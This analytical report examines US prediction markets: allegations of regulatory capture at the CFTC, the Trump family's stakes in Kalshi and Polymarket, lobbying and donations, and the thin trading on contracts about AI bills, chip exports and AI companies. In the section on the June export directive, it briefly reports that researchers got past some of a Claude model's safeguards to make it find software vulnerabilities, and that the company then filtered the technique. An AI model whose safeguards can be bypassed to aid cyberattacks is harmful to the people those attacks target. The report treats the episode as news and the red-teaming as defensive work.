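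Kalshi paid Donald Trump Jr. for his advisory role and gave him shares worth more than $300,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Donald Trump Jr.’s firm leads $1 billion funding round for Polymarket* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. It is unclear whether the shares were worth that much when he received them. Their value could have changed a lot since then, because Michigan Public (2025) reported that Kalshi's valuation had doubled within months, and it reached about $22 billion in May 2026.

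Trump Jr. also has an interest in Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. He became a partner in the venture capital firm 1789 Capital in 2024, and the firm invested "double-digit millions" of dollars in Polymarket in August 2025 (Primack, 2025, *Scoop*). Trump Jr. joined Polymarket's advisory board, without pay. By the summer of 2026 the firm had invested about $200 million. On 31 August it said it would lead a new $1 billion funding round and contribute about $300 million, bringing its total to around $500 million.

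The round values Polymarket at $21 billion, so the latest $300 million buys about 1.4% of the company. The firm bought its earlier shares at a lower price, so its whole stake is larger. The biggest shareholder, with about 22%, is Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, according to 鲍's Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *特朗普之子参股基金入股Polymarket，“预测市场巨头”估值达210亿美元*.

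The Justice Department and the CFTC closed their investigations of Polymarket before 1789 Capital invested in it, which complicates the simplest accusation, that the investment ended them. A source told Primack that the firm had waited until Polymarket had a clear legal path back into the United States. But the firm's founder, Omeed Malik, had been talking to Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, for about 18 months by the time it invested. And from August 2025, the president's son stood to gain or lose from CFTC decisions about Polymarket.

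Trump Jr. told the Times that he invested as a private citizen and had "no policy position and no role within the administration whatsoever". When Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, asked 1789 Capital in August 2026 for its list of investments and its communications with the government, the firm's lawyer dismissed the talk of conflicts of interest as baseless political slogans.

However, Trump Jr. has argued the industry's case to public officials. In early March 2026, Montana's attorney general interviewed him on stage at a meeting of Republican state attorneys general in New Orleans. He told the audience that the real "vested interest" was the gambling companies, which were trying to protect their monopolies, according to Raw Story's *Don Jr's secret prediction market remarks emerge* (2026). The account comes from four people who had heard about the exchange and spoke to the Times.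 He seems to have changed few minds. Dina (2026), in *Trump Jr’s fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round*, reports that 44 state attorneys general deny that the CFTC has any authority over sports contracts.

The president has his own interest in prediction markets through Trump Media & Technology Group, the company behind his social network, Truth Social. In October 2025 it made an exclusive deal with Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, to offer a prediction market called Truth Predict to the network's users. Common Dreams reported that Crypto.com's parent company gave $30 million that year to the president's super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

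Trump Media also sells trading firms a fast, machine-readable feed of Truth Social posts, including the president's. Fortune (2026) notes that subscribers may be able to react seconds before the public. If the president announced a chip export order on Truth Social, they could buy the contract on that order before other traders had read the post.

On 12 November 2026, about a week after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Kalshi said that Trump Jr. was no longer its adviser. A spokeswoman called it a mutual decision that followed his firm's investment in a competitor (ABC News, *Donald Trump Jr. exits advisory role at prediction market Kalshi*, 2026). That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Kalshi had accepted that investment in 2025. Democrats had said they would investigate the family's dealings with both companies, and in September a Republican, Senator John Curtis of Utah,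 had sought a subpoena to make Trump Jr. answer questions from the Judiciary Committee (Tupikova, *Senator Curtis Asks for a Subpoena of Donald Trump Jr*, 2026). Trump Jr. remains a partner in 1789 Capital, so he keeps the larger of his two interests.

### Selig, his advisers and the CFTC's staff

Before he joined the government, Michael Selig was a partner at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a law firm that represents Polymarket. *Meet the Trump Official Who’s Trying to Protect Prediction Markets* (Perez and Thakker, 2026) reports that his clients included a venture capital firm that led Kalshi's funding round in the summer of 2025. Financial regulators often come from firms like this, and a former client is not a current financial interest. His background would matter less if other commissioners could outvote him, but in June 2026 he was still the only member of the five-seat CFTC. The Republican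 chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee that oversees the agency had jointly asked the president to fill the other four seats.

In February 2026, days before the CFTC filed its first brief against the states, Selig appointed executives from Polymarket, Kalshi, Crypto.com, DraftKings and FanDuel to a committee that advises the agency on new rules. Regulators need advice from people who run the markets, and such committees don't vote on rules. The members don't all want the same thing, since DraftKings and FanDuel compete with Kalshi. But DraftKings had just announced its own prediction market, so it too would gain from a permissive CFTC.

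The most serious allegations concern the agency's staff. They come from a Times investigation published on 24 May 2026, based on agency records and interviews with more than 30 current and former staff members and company officials. The Block's *NYT investigation alleges CFTC purged staff who questioned Trump-tied crypto firms* (2026) summarises its main findings. Polymarket, Crypto.com and Gemini Titan (an affiliate of the Gemini crypto exchange), all with links to the Trump family, needed the CFTC's approval for their prediction markets. Career officials had doubts about all three. Caroline Pham, the acting chairman until December 2025, and her senior counsel, Brigitte Weyls, intervened to help each company.

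Polymarket asked the CFTC for permission to let customers trade through intermediaries, which could make insider trading easier to hide. Less than two weeks later it announced the investment from 1789 Capital. In November 2025 Rahul Varma, the acting head of market oversight, and Rachel Berdansky, the deputy compliance director, met the company and questioned its safeguards against fraud, but the CFTC approved the request. After that meeting, the agency put Berdansky on leave and investigated her. She has since retired, and the agency has also forced Varma out, according to The Daily Beast.

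Gemini Titan's case is better documented. While CFTC staff were still examining its application, Weyls reportedly sent them a draft memo that recommended approval. Normally the staff write the recommendation and the commissioners decide. The CFTC soon approved the application, and in March 2026 Weyls became Gemini Titan's general counsel. Pham went to MoonPay, a crypto company that has an exclusive prediction-market partnership with Polymarket.

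By Christmas 2025, five officials were on leave and under internal investigation. Two had raised questions about the companies, and three had enforced the law against crypto firms. According to the Times, none of them learned what they had done wrong. Current and former employees said colleagues took this to mean "Don't cause trouble for those industries." Pham and Weyls did not answer the Times's questions. Polymarket told the paper that its safeguards were strong, and a White House spokesman said, "There are no conflicts of interest."

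Much of what politicians have since said about the CFTC rests on this one investigation. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited it repeatedly in a letter of 5 June that accused the agency of "reported capture by industry". She asked Selig for the staff analyses and dissenting memos on each of the 2025 approvals, and for the agency's communications with the platforms in the 90 days before them. Those records would show whether the staff's objections were sound and whether the companies asked for the interventions. Until someone outside the agency sees them, the case for capture depends on the Times's sources, who are numerous but include people who lost their jobs.

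### Lobbyists and donations in both parties

Kalshi spent $615,000 on federal lobbying in 2025 and $1.8 million in the first half of 2026. Polymarket's parent company spent $270,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, and the industry's trade group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, spent $190,000. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against the industry, compiled these figures in a November 2026 report, which NJTODAY.NEWS summarises in *Watchdog report says Kalshi, Polymarket spending millions to sway Washington* (2026). The companies also lobby state governments. *Kalshi Is Lobbying States to Fight Off Regulations for Prediction Markets* (Cleary, 2026) puts this effort at about $3 million and reports that Kalshi leads it.

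Some of the money pays lobbyists who used to work for the officials they now lobby. NOTUS's *Prediction Markets Bet on Lobbying for Policy Wins* reports that Keaghan Ames, a Polymarket lobbyist, was a senior policy adviser at the CFTC. *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) found that almost all of Kalshi's more than two dozen federal lobbyists had worked in Congress. Two were legislative directors for Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and another was a spokesperson for Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the industry's harshest critics.

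According to the Miami Herald, Kalshi in 2024 hired the firm of Blanche Lincoln, a former Democratic senator from Arkansas who helped to write the 2010 law on which Kalshi relies. In the 2010 Senate debate, Lincoln said that the special rule would let the CFTC stop contracts on events such as the Super Bowl, because they would serve no purpose except gambling.

The best-known Republican recruit after Trump Jr. is Taylor Budowich, who ran the main pro-Trump super PAC and was later a White House deputy chief of staff until 2025. On 22 May 2026 Kalshi announced that he would advise Americans for Fair Markets, a new group it backs to campaign against casinos and sportsbooks, according to The Block's *Kalshi-backed prediction market advocacy group debuts with support from former Trump aide* (2026). Kalshi's head of congressional affairs, Tony Hanagan, is a former Republican Senate aide, and Polymarket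 hired David Urban, a former Trump campaign adviser.

Kalshi has also recruited Democrats. Since the start of 2026 it has hired two former Biden White House officials, one as a policy adviser and the other, John Bivona, as head of government relations, according to *Kalshi Is Cozy With Trump* (Sledge, 2026). Bivona also sits on the board of the group that Budowich advises. In April Kalshi hired Stephanie Cutter, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The trade group's president is Sean Patrick Maloney, who used to run the House Democrats' campaign committee, and its senior adviser is Patrick McHenry, a Republican who used to chair the House Financial Services Committee.

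Kalshi's co-founders, Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, have given $614,700 to Republicans and $377,300 to Democrats for the 2026 elections. NOTUS's *Kalshi Co-founders Are Hedging Their Bets on 2026 Midterms*, an analysis of federal records, found that the money went to 62 Democratic campaigns and 34 Republican ones. Many recipients have a say in how Congress regulates the industry. The founders gave $14,000 to the Senate campaign of Angie Craig, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the CFTC. Mansour gave $22,000 to a fundraising committee for Bryan Steil, a Republican who introduced a bill to stop members of Congress from betting on prediction markets.

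Kalshi itself gave $20,000 in April 2025 to committees linked to Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, according to Follow the Crypto. Polymarket's Coplan donated more than $90,000 to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and the Democratic National Committee in 2024 and has given nothing to federal campaigns since.

Kalshi's spokeswoman says that its leaders support candidates from both parties, as executives at many regulated companies do. Bivona told Sledge that the company has backed bills from both parties to protect consumers, ban insider trading and give the CFTC enough resources. Ella Fanger of Demand Progress thinks the companies want Democratic champions so that they don't have to depend on the president's allies. Both explanations could be true. The donations to Democrats can't explain much of why the CFTC changed, since Democrats had no power over it at the time. They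 look more like an attempt to gain protection before January, when Democrats take over the committees that could investigate the industry or ban many of its contracts.

The platforms' opponents have spent more. Between April and June 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket's parent together spent $590,000 on federal lobbying. DraftKings, FanDuel and the American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade group, spent $1.46 million, though some of that was for other issues. Win for America, a super PAC funded by sports betting companies, raised $43 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $29 million in the second, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *More than $72 million already spent in midterm elections*. If lobbying and campaign money were enough to buy the CFTC's support, the sportsbooks should have received more support than Kalshi.

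### What capture means

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) set out the classic theory of regulatory capture. A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. Each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to be worth organising over. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit.

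Stigler's theory partly fits prediction markets. Kalshi wants the CFTC's supervision because it hopes to escape state gambling law that way. But in the theory, an industry wants its regulator to keep newcomers out, and the CFTC has been letting them in. The losers in the theory are also a scattered public, whereas the opponents here are well-organised casinos, sportsbooks, tribes and 44 attorneys general.

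Stigler's theory also makes capture too easy to allege, because almost every rule helps someone in the industry, and a good rule may help both the industry and the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must first give a defensible account of the public interest, clear enough that others could show it to be wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately pursued this change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

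Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a different regulator. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public still benefits from the regulation.

### Testing the charge against the CFTC

Whether this is regulatory capture depends almost entirely on how the public interest is defined. The CFTC has plainly abandoned the public interest if that means letting each state control gambling, but has moved towards it if that means giving Americans a national market in which to hedge risks and produce forecasts. Reasonable people hold both views, and federal appeals courts disagree about which one Congress wrote into law.

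A narrower account of the public interest avoids this dispute. Any regulator that claims authority over event contracts, whether or not it ought to have it, should decide applications on their merits and have the staff and the will to catch fraud, manipulation and insider trading. Selig would presumably agree, since he tells the courts that the CFTC already does so. This is also the part of the public interest that most affects prices in markets on AI policy.

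By this standard, policy moved in the wrong direction. According to Warren's figures, the CFTC lost about a quarter of its staff while claiming sole authority over a market that grew several-fold. It brought 58 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year and 11 in the first 12 months of the new administration. In July, in another letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked Congress's audit office to examine the effect of the cuts. By late May 2026 the agency had brought one case over prediction markets, against a soldier who allegedly bet on a secret military operation. Demand Progress adds that the rule proposed in June does little about insider trading.

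Warren also compares $17.1 billion in penalties and repayments in 2024 with less than $1 billion afterwards, but about $12.7 billion of the 2024 total came from the case against the failed crypto exchange FTX. The staff cuts were part of a purge across the whole government, and enforcement fell in the CFTC's other markets too, so prediction markets would have lost some supervision even if Kalshi and Polymarket had never hired any advisers.

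The third part of the test, whether the industry caused the change, is the difficult one. The Gemini Titan case comes closest to meeting it. If the Times is right, an official overrode the staff on behalf of the company and then went to work for it. Tyler Winklevoss, one of the company's founders, had also pressed Brian Quintenz, the president's first choice for chairman, to give priority to Gemini's complaint against the CFTC's own lawyers, according to messages Quintenz published. Quintenz would not commit himself, the Winklevoss twins lobbied against him, and the president withdrew the nomination.

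The industry was divided in that episode. Quintenz sat on Kalshi's board, and another part of the industry defeated his nomination. The episode also shows that a company with access to the president could influence who ran the agency, and later nominees have presumably noticed.

The evidence against Kalshi is circumstantial. It hired Trump Jr. in January 2025, the CFTC dropped its appeal over election contracts in May, and the agency later sided with Kalshi in court. Nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that the hire led to the CFTC's actions. The evidence against Polymarket is stronger because staff members who questioned its safeguards lost their posts, but the claim that they lost them for that reason is still an inference from timing. Both companies deny that their ties to the Trumps affected regulation.

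The main pressure may have come from the president rather than the industry. He wrote on Truth Social that prediction markets would "thrive" under his leadership, and in late May 2026 he called the CFTC's exclusive authority "critically important". If he wanted the agency to favour an industry in which his family invests, that would be better described as self-dealing than as regulatory capture, and it would not require any lobbying by Kalshi. Self-dealing and capture can occur together, since a company that hires the president's son gives the president a reason to care about it. But they would call for different remedies, because limits on lobbying would not address a president's investments.

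### The evidence against capture

Kalshi beat the CFTC in court in September 2024, when Biden was president and Trump Jr. had no role at Kalshi. A neutral agency might well have dropped its appeal after that loss. But the ruling covered only election contracts, so it can't explain why the CFTC did nothing about sports contracts a few months later or why it removed its own staff.

The new policy may also reflect sincere belief. Both Republican commissioners, one of them Pham, voted against the 2024 proposal to ban gaming contracts. They objected to officials judging which contracts are worthwhile, a familiar free-market position that Selig repeats. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the platforms' money explains the CFTC's view of its jurisdiction. Free-market belief explains less about the CFTC's approach to supervision, because someone who holds it can still want fraud investigated.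 Sincere belief also doesn't rule out capture. James Kwak argued in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that regulators can absorb an industry's way of thinking from the people around them, and Selig has spent most of his career among people who think that way.

Many Republicans object to the CFTC's policy. Mueller's *Prediction markets won over Trump* reports that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, criticised Selig's claim of authority over the states, and that Senators Mike Lee and Cindy Hyde-Smith had already raised concerns about federal regulation. John Boozman, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the CFTC, called the industry "the Wild West". In May, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began an investigation of insider trading on both platforms. These objections show that the industry hasn't won over the whole party, but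 they are much weaker evidence about its influence on the CFTC, where one person makes the decisions.

The CFTC reportedly warned Kalshi to expect charges for listing contracts without notice. This is better evidence against capture, since an agency wholly under Kalshi's control would be unlikely to threaten it. But a regulator can punish a failure to give notice without restricting the business. A large penalty, or a case over weak surveillance of insider trading, would be stronger evidence.

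Capture therefore seems likely in the CFTC's supervision and unproven in its fight with the states. On supervision, the evidence meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The third part is plausible for Polymarket and Gemini Titan and weaker for Kalshi. Weak capture is the right category, because the agency still brings some cases and issues warnings. The records Warren requested could change this judgement in either direction, and Democrats will be able to subpoena them from January. Until then, anyone reading a price on an AI bill should assume the platform's own surveillance is the main protection against manipulation.

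### Who owns both a platform and part of the AI industry

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, is the clearest link between prediction markets and AI policy. Caproasia lists it among the investors in Kalshi, an exchange where people can trade contracts about AI legislation. The firm is also a leading funder of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from AI investors and executives. The super PAC supports candidates who want a single national policy on AI and opposes some who have written state AI laws.

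Mueller compares the platforms with AI companies, which are asking the federal government to override state AI laws just as Kalshi is asking it to override state gambling laws. The campaigns are separate, but a member of Congress who accepts that an exchange can't operate under 50 sets of state rules has already accepted much of the argument for overriding state AI laws.

Other Kalshi investors on Caproasia's list have large interests in AI companies. CapitalG is a fund owned by Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google builds the Gemini models. Sequoia has invested in OpenAI. Contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking therefore partly concern the businesses of Kalshi's shareholders.

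On Polymarket's side, 1789 Capital has bought shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, and Reflection AI, which develops AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It has also invested in SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The president, whose son is a partner at the firm, could change the value of several of these holdings by signing an export order.

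No public evidence shows that any of these stakes has altered an AI market. The allegations from the Times, Warren and Demand Progress concern approvals, staff and money, not the listing, wording, price or settlement of any contract about AI.

The platforms' owners would also earn little in fees from a single contract, which is a reason to expect little interference of that kind from them. Suppose a contract on a chip export order attracted $10 million of trading and the platform kept 1% as fees. An owner of 5% of the platform would have a claim on $5,000 of the $100,000 in fees. The same order could change the value of a large holding in a chipmaker by millions of dollars, so an investor who owned both would care far more about the order than about the fees from betting on it.

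Total fees do matter, however, as does the platform's right to operate. Fortune (2026) pointed out in April that the president's unpredictability brings the platforms more bets, and therefore more revenue, whichever way he decides. For 1789 Capital, the most valuable decision the government can make about Polymarket is to let it keep taking those bets. The CFTC, Congress and the courts make that decision, not people who trade on AI.

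## The markets on AI laws, chip exports and AI companies

How much an owner's or adviser's stake could distort the price in an AI market depends partly on how much people trade in it. Kalshi, Polymarket and the forecasting sites have listed questions on AI laws, chip exports and the decisions of AI companies. People have traded millions of dollars on a few company events, a few thousand on chip exports and almost nothing on AI bills.

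### Bills in Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals. The Commerce Department now controls those sales through export licences. In January 2026 it eased its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and Lawfare describes the bill as Congress's response. Congress would have 30 days to review a licence and could veto it, according to *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*, an article on the traders' site Prediction Hunt. A Senate version that Senator Banks's office (2026) published in May would also write into law a ban on exporting the most capable chips to foreign adversaries. By mid-July a version had gone into a manager's amendment, a package of changes to a larger bill. This version cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item from his office.

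Polymarket's contract on the AI OVERWATCH Act belongs to a set called "Which bills will become law in 2026?". It pays Yes if a law that puts AI-chip exports under "mandatory congressional review with a statutory blocking period" is in force by 31 December 2026. The rules name the Act as one bill that would qualify, though the Congress.gov link beside it leads to a different bill. Any other law with the same kind of review would also count. If Congress passed the Act with its ban on the best chips but without the congressional review, the contract would pay No.

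In May, the contracts on Polymarket's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* page had drawn $99,545 of trading in total, 96% of it on a surveillance bill and a housing bill. Nobody had traded the AI-chip licensing contract, yet the page showed a 31% chance that the bill would become law. By 1 July, a list published by Accrue showed 55%, and still nobody had traded the contract.

A price can move like this when a website shows the midpoint of the spread. If the only bid is 12 cents and the only ask is 50 cents, the site shows 31%. A new bid of 40 cents then raises the figure to 45% without any trade. The same seems to have happened across most of the set. A contract on the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build location checks into certain advanced chips, rose from 38% to 61% between the two dates while its total volume stayed at $46. One on the SELF DRIVE Act rose from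 27% to 50% while its volume stayed at $28.

The licensing contract did trade later. Before the November midterms, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading, counted eight transactions by four traders, worth $41 in total. The order book had $57 of liquidity.

Prediction Hunt nevertheless based a long political analysis on this price. It said the odds had fallen from 42% to 29% in three days because the Commerce Department had withdrawn a plan for licensing chips worldwide and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that export controls had backfired. The 29% is the average of Kalshi's 24% and Polymarket's 34%. The article describes the 10-point gap as "real disagreement among traders", but the Polymarket contract had almost no traders. Prediction Hunt gives no trading volume for either platform.

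The article is also wrong about what Polymarket's contract covers. It suggests that 29% may be too low because the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips through foreign cloud services. As the article describes it, that bill does not involve review by Congress, so its passage would not make the contract pay.

The clearest question on whether a federal law will override state AI laws is Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which uses play money. It stood at 24% after 13 people had traded it. Its author deliberately worded it broadly. A law that only penalised states for regulating AI would count, as would one that overrode only some kinds of state AI law, but an executive order would not. Because the 24% includes these much narrower laws, the implied chance that Congress will sweep state AI laws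 away is lower.

Kalshi has a broad real-money contract on whether AI regulation will become law in 2026. According to the rules on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* page, a ban on exporting AI software to one particular country could qualify if it applied to large language models, so a Yes would not show that Congress had put any new duty on AI companies at home.

### Nvidia's H200 and the two governments

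In Kalshi's main contract on chip exports, traders bet on whether Nvidia H200 chips will reach China before 2027. The rules require a listed source to confirm that at least one H200 has physically arrived in mainland China. Export licences, purchase orders and payments do not count, and neither do deliveries to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan unless the chips then travel on to the mainland.

The president had already announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and from 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, on conditions that included testing in the United States and a 25% payment to the US government. But Chinese customs had been blocking the chips since January, and officials in Beijing had told companies to buy Chinese ones, such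 as Huawei's, where they could. Octagon AI (2026), a site that compares its own model's forecasts with Kalshi's prices, found no deliveries as of 27 May.

On 19 May the price rose from 7 cents to 79 cents. Octagon AI gives two incompatible accounts of the jump. In one place it credits reports of the American licences, and in another it finds no news that day that would explain the move. The licences are a poor explanation because they don't count under the contract's rules and the obstacle was in Beijing. A simpler possibility is that few people were watching, since only 6,992 contracts had changed hands in total by late May. Yes then cost 86 cents and No cost 20 cents, which implies a spread of about 6 cents. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* listed a price of 65% on 3 June, with $161 traded over the previous day and about $5,300 in total.

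Even if 65% was a fair estimate, it would be weak evidence about American policy, because a chip arrives only if both governments let it through. The chance of delivery is roughly the chance that Washington keeps allowing sales, multiplied by the chance that Beijing lets the chips in if it does. A trader who thinks those chances are 95% and 68% arrives at about 65%, but so does a trader who thinks they are 70% and 93%, so the price doesn't show how likely traders think Washington is to keep allowing sales. Since the licences already existed, most of the uncertainty in May and June was probably about Beijing.

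The market could also resolve Yes without either government's consent, because the rules do not require a delivery to be legal. Read literally, they would count a confirmed report of one smuggled H200 in Shenzhen as a Yes.

A question about permission alone is easier to interpret. Metaculus asked in *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* whether Washington would let Nvidia export a better chip than the H200 to China before 14 March 2026. The answer was No. About 1,800 forecasters took part, far more than any AI policy contract has attracted, though they had no money at stake. Beijing's policy could still affect the answer. The page listed China's own block on the H200 among the factors lowering the chances, presumably because Washington has less reason to license a better chip if Beijing turns away the weaker one.

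### The June directive against Anthropic

The busiest AI policy question of 2026 arose unexpectedly from an export control directive to Anthropic. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

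The directive did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past some of the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

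Within a day or so of the directive, Polymarket offered contracts on when Fable 5 would return for US customers, with a separate contract for each deadline. Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) reported $53,000 of trading and 370 traders on 14 June. Kalshi listed similar contracts. The table gives prices at three points, and the last column shows each contract's outcome under its wording, based on the dates Anthropic published.

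| Fable 5 back | Platform | Price | Date of price | Result under the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 15 June | Polymarket | 17% | about 14 June | No |
| by 22 June | Polymarket | 60% | about 14 June | No |
| by 1 July | Polymarket | 74% | about 14 June | Yes |
| before 1 July | Kalshi | 57% | 17 June | No |
| before 10 July | Kalshi | 67% | 17 June | Yes |
| before 17 July | Kalshi | 75% | 17 June | Yes |
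| by 26 June | Polymarket | 25% | 24 June | No |
| by 30 June | Polymarket | 41% | 24 June | No |
| by 1 July | Polymarket | 65% | 24 June | Yes |
| by 31 July | Polymarket | 91% | 24 June | Yes |

The prices come from Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) page, a Kalshi news post, and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026), a page on a site that monitors Polymarket.

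Traders were too optimistic at first. Two days into the suspension, they gave a 60% chance that it would end within about a week, but it lasted more than two weeks. They did better on the longer deadlines. The two platforms' contracts on the turn of the month look almost identical but should have paid opposite sides, because the model came back on 1 July, which "by 1 July" includes and "before 1 July" excludes. The gap between 57% on Kalshi and 74% on Polymarket may therefore reflect this one-day difference rather than a disagreement about the government.

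On 24 June Polymarket's price for Fable 5's return by 1 July was 24 cents higher than its price for a return by 30 June. The difference implied a chance of nearly one in four that the model would return on 1 July, the day it did. This gap may mean little, because different people trade each deadline at different times, and the neighbouring contract for 29 June had drawn just $97. Reporters were also learning about the talks, so part of what the market was pricing in late June was already in the news. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), sources said during the week before the controls ended that the model could be back within days.

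The price of a contract with a 3 July deadline caught up quickly. On the afternoon of 1 July it stood at 99 cents, up 75 cents in a day, with a spread of 0.7 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026). All $50,500 of the contract's trading took place in those 24 hours, so the starting price of about 24 cents may have been little more than an opening quote on a new contract.

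These contracts depended on what Anthropic did, and only indirectly on government policy. Under Polymarket's wording, a return still counted if it excluded some customers by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have brought Fable 5 back for Americans alone, and the contracts would have paid Yes with the directive still in force. The limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June did not count because the wording required public access. The 26 June contract had drawn about $160,000 by that date, more than the contract for any other deadline on Orrery's list.

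Polymarket listed a contract on the policy itself, which would pay Yes if the president, the government or Anthropic announced an end to the ban on foreign users. Struct (2026) found that 14 people had traded $334 on it, while the contracts on Anthropic's side of the dispute had drawn about 160 times as much. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick settled the question in a letter of 30 June telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence.

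### Rankings, release dates, share listings and a chief executive

Platforms offer many other contracts on AI companies, including one on a pause in Anthropic's training, and have listed one on federal review of AI models. Kalshi's news post of 17 June gives two prices that journalists like to quote. Traders put the chance that Anthropic's Claude would be the best AI at the end of 2026 at 62.4%, and the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public before OpenAI at 77%. The post doesn't give the trading volume for either. A contract on the "best AI" has to settle on something checkable, such as a public ranking, so its price is only a forecast of that result, not a judgement about quality.

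Release-date contracts are bets on when a company will release a named model, and the company's staff know the date before anyone else does. According to Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release*, moving one such contract by 5 points would have cost $5,252 after the price had reached 100 cents. If that figure is right, it is about as much as the total amount traded in contracts on Nvidia's H200 up to early June.

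Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's share listing show more clearly where traders put their money. Traders choose among seven ranges for the company's valuation at listing, or bet that it will not list by the end of 2027. By 4 November, trading in the contracts had reached $319,365 since they opened in August, according to Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* page. The favourite, at 65.5%, was a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The largest share of the trading, $127,216, was in the range above that, which by then had an 18% chance. Anthropic had just filed accounts that showed steep losses, and traders had apparently lowered their expectations.

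That page also gives the prices at which a customer could buy. Yes on the favourite cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes would have cost about $1.14, although exactly one of them had to pay $1. The quoted 65.5% is the midpoint of the spread on the favourite, and with a gap this wide it is better read as somewhere in the sixties.

The most money went to the question of whether Jensen Huang would return as Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2026 people traded more than $11 million on three related contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On a Sunday night traders priced his return at 11%, and hours later he was back. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%*, reports that the odds flipped within minutes of the company's announcement. One surprise doesn't prove the 11% price wrong, but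 this is a clear case of traders in a heavily traded market learning of a company's decision from its own announcement.

### The sums side by side

The next table lists the trading volume on some of these contracts, and on a few outside AI for comparison. The figures are from different dates, and the usual method of counting volume overstates the money traded, so only the rough sizes matter.

| Question | Platform | Volume | Counted |
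|---|---|---|---|
| Congress gets a review of AI-chip exports | Polymarket | $41 | before the midterms |
| Chips must carry location checks | Polymarket | $46 | 1 July 2026 |
| Government lifts the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 | Polymarket | $334 | mid-June 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 chips reach China | Kalshi | about $5,300 | 3 June 2026 |
| Fable 5 back by 26 June | Polymarket | about $160,000 | 24 June 2026 |
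| Anthropic's valuation at listing | Polymarket | $319,365 | 4 November 2026 |
| Minnesota's Senate race | Kalshi | over $1.8 million | October 2026 |
| Huang's return to Nvidia, three contracts | Both | over $11 million | November 2026 |
| Republicans keep the Senate | Polymarket | $57.6 million | before the midterms |
| All sport, in one week | Both | over $2.5 billion | 2025 |

The Minnesota figure comes from News From The States' *Election betting is booming as the midterms near* (2026), and the sports figure comes from The Information.

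For every dollar that people traded on congressional review of chip exports, they traded about $1.4 million on Republican control of the Senate. The gap is unlikely to close by itself, because someone who buys No on a bill in May may have to wait until the end of December to be paid, while a bet on a football match pays out the same evening. A well-informed trader also has almost nothing to win when the order book has $57 of liquidity, so whoever posted the last bid sets the price.

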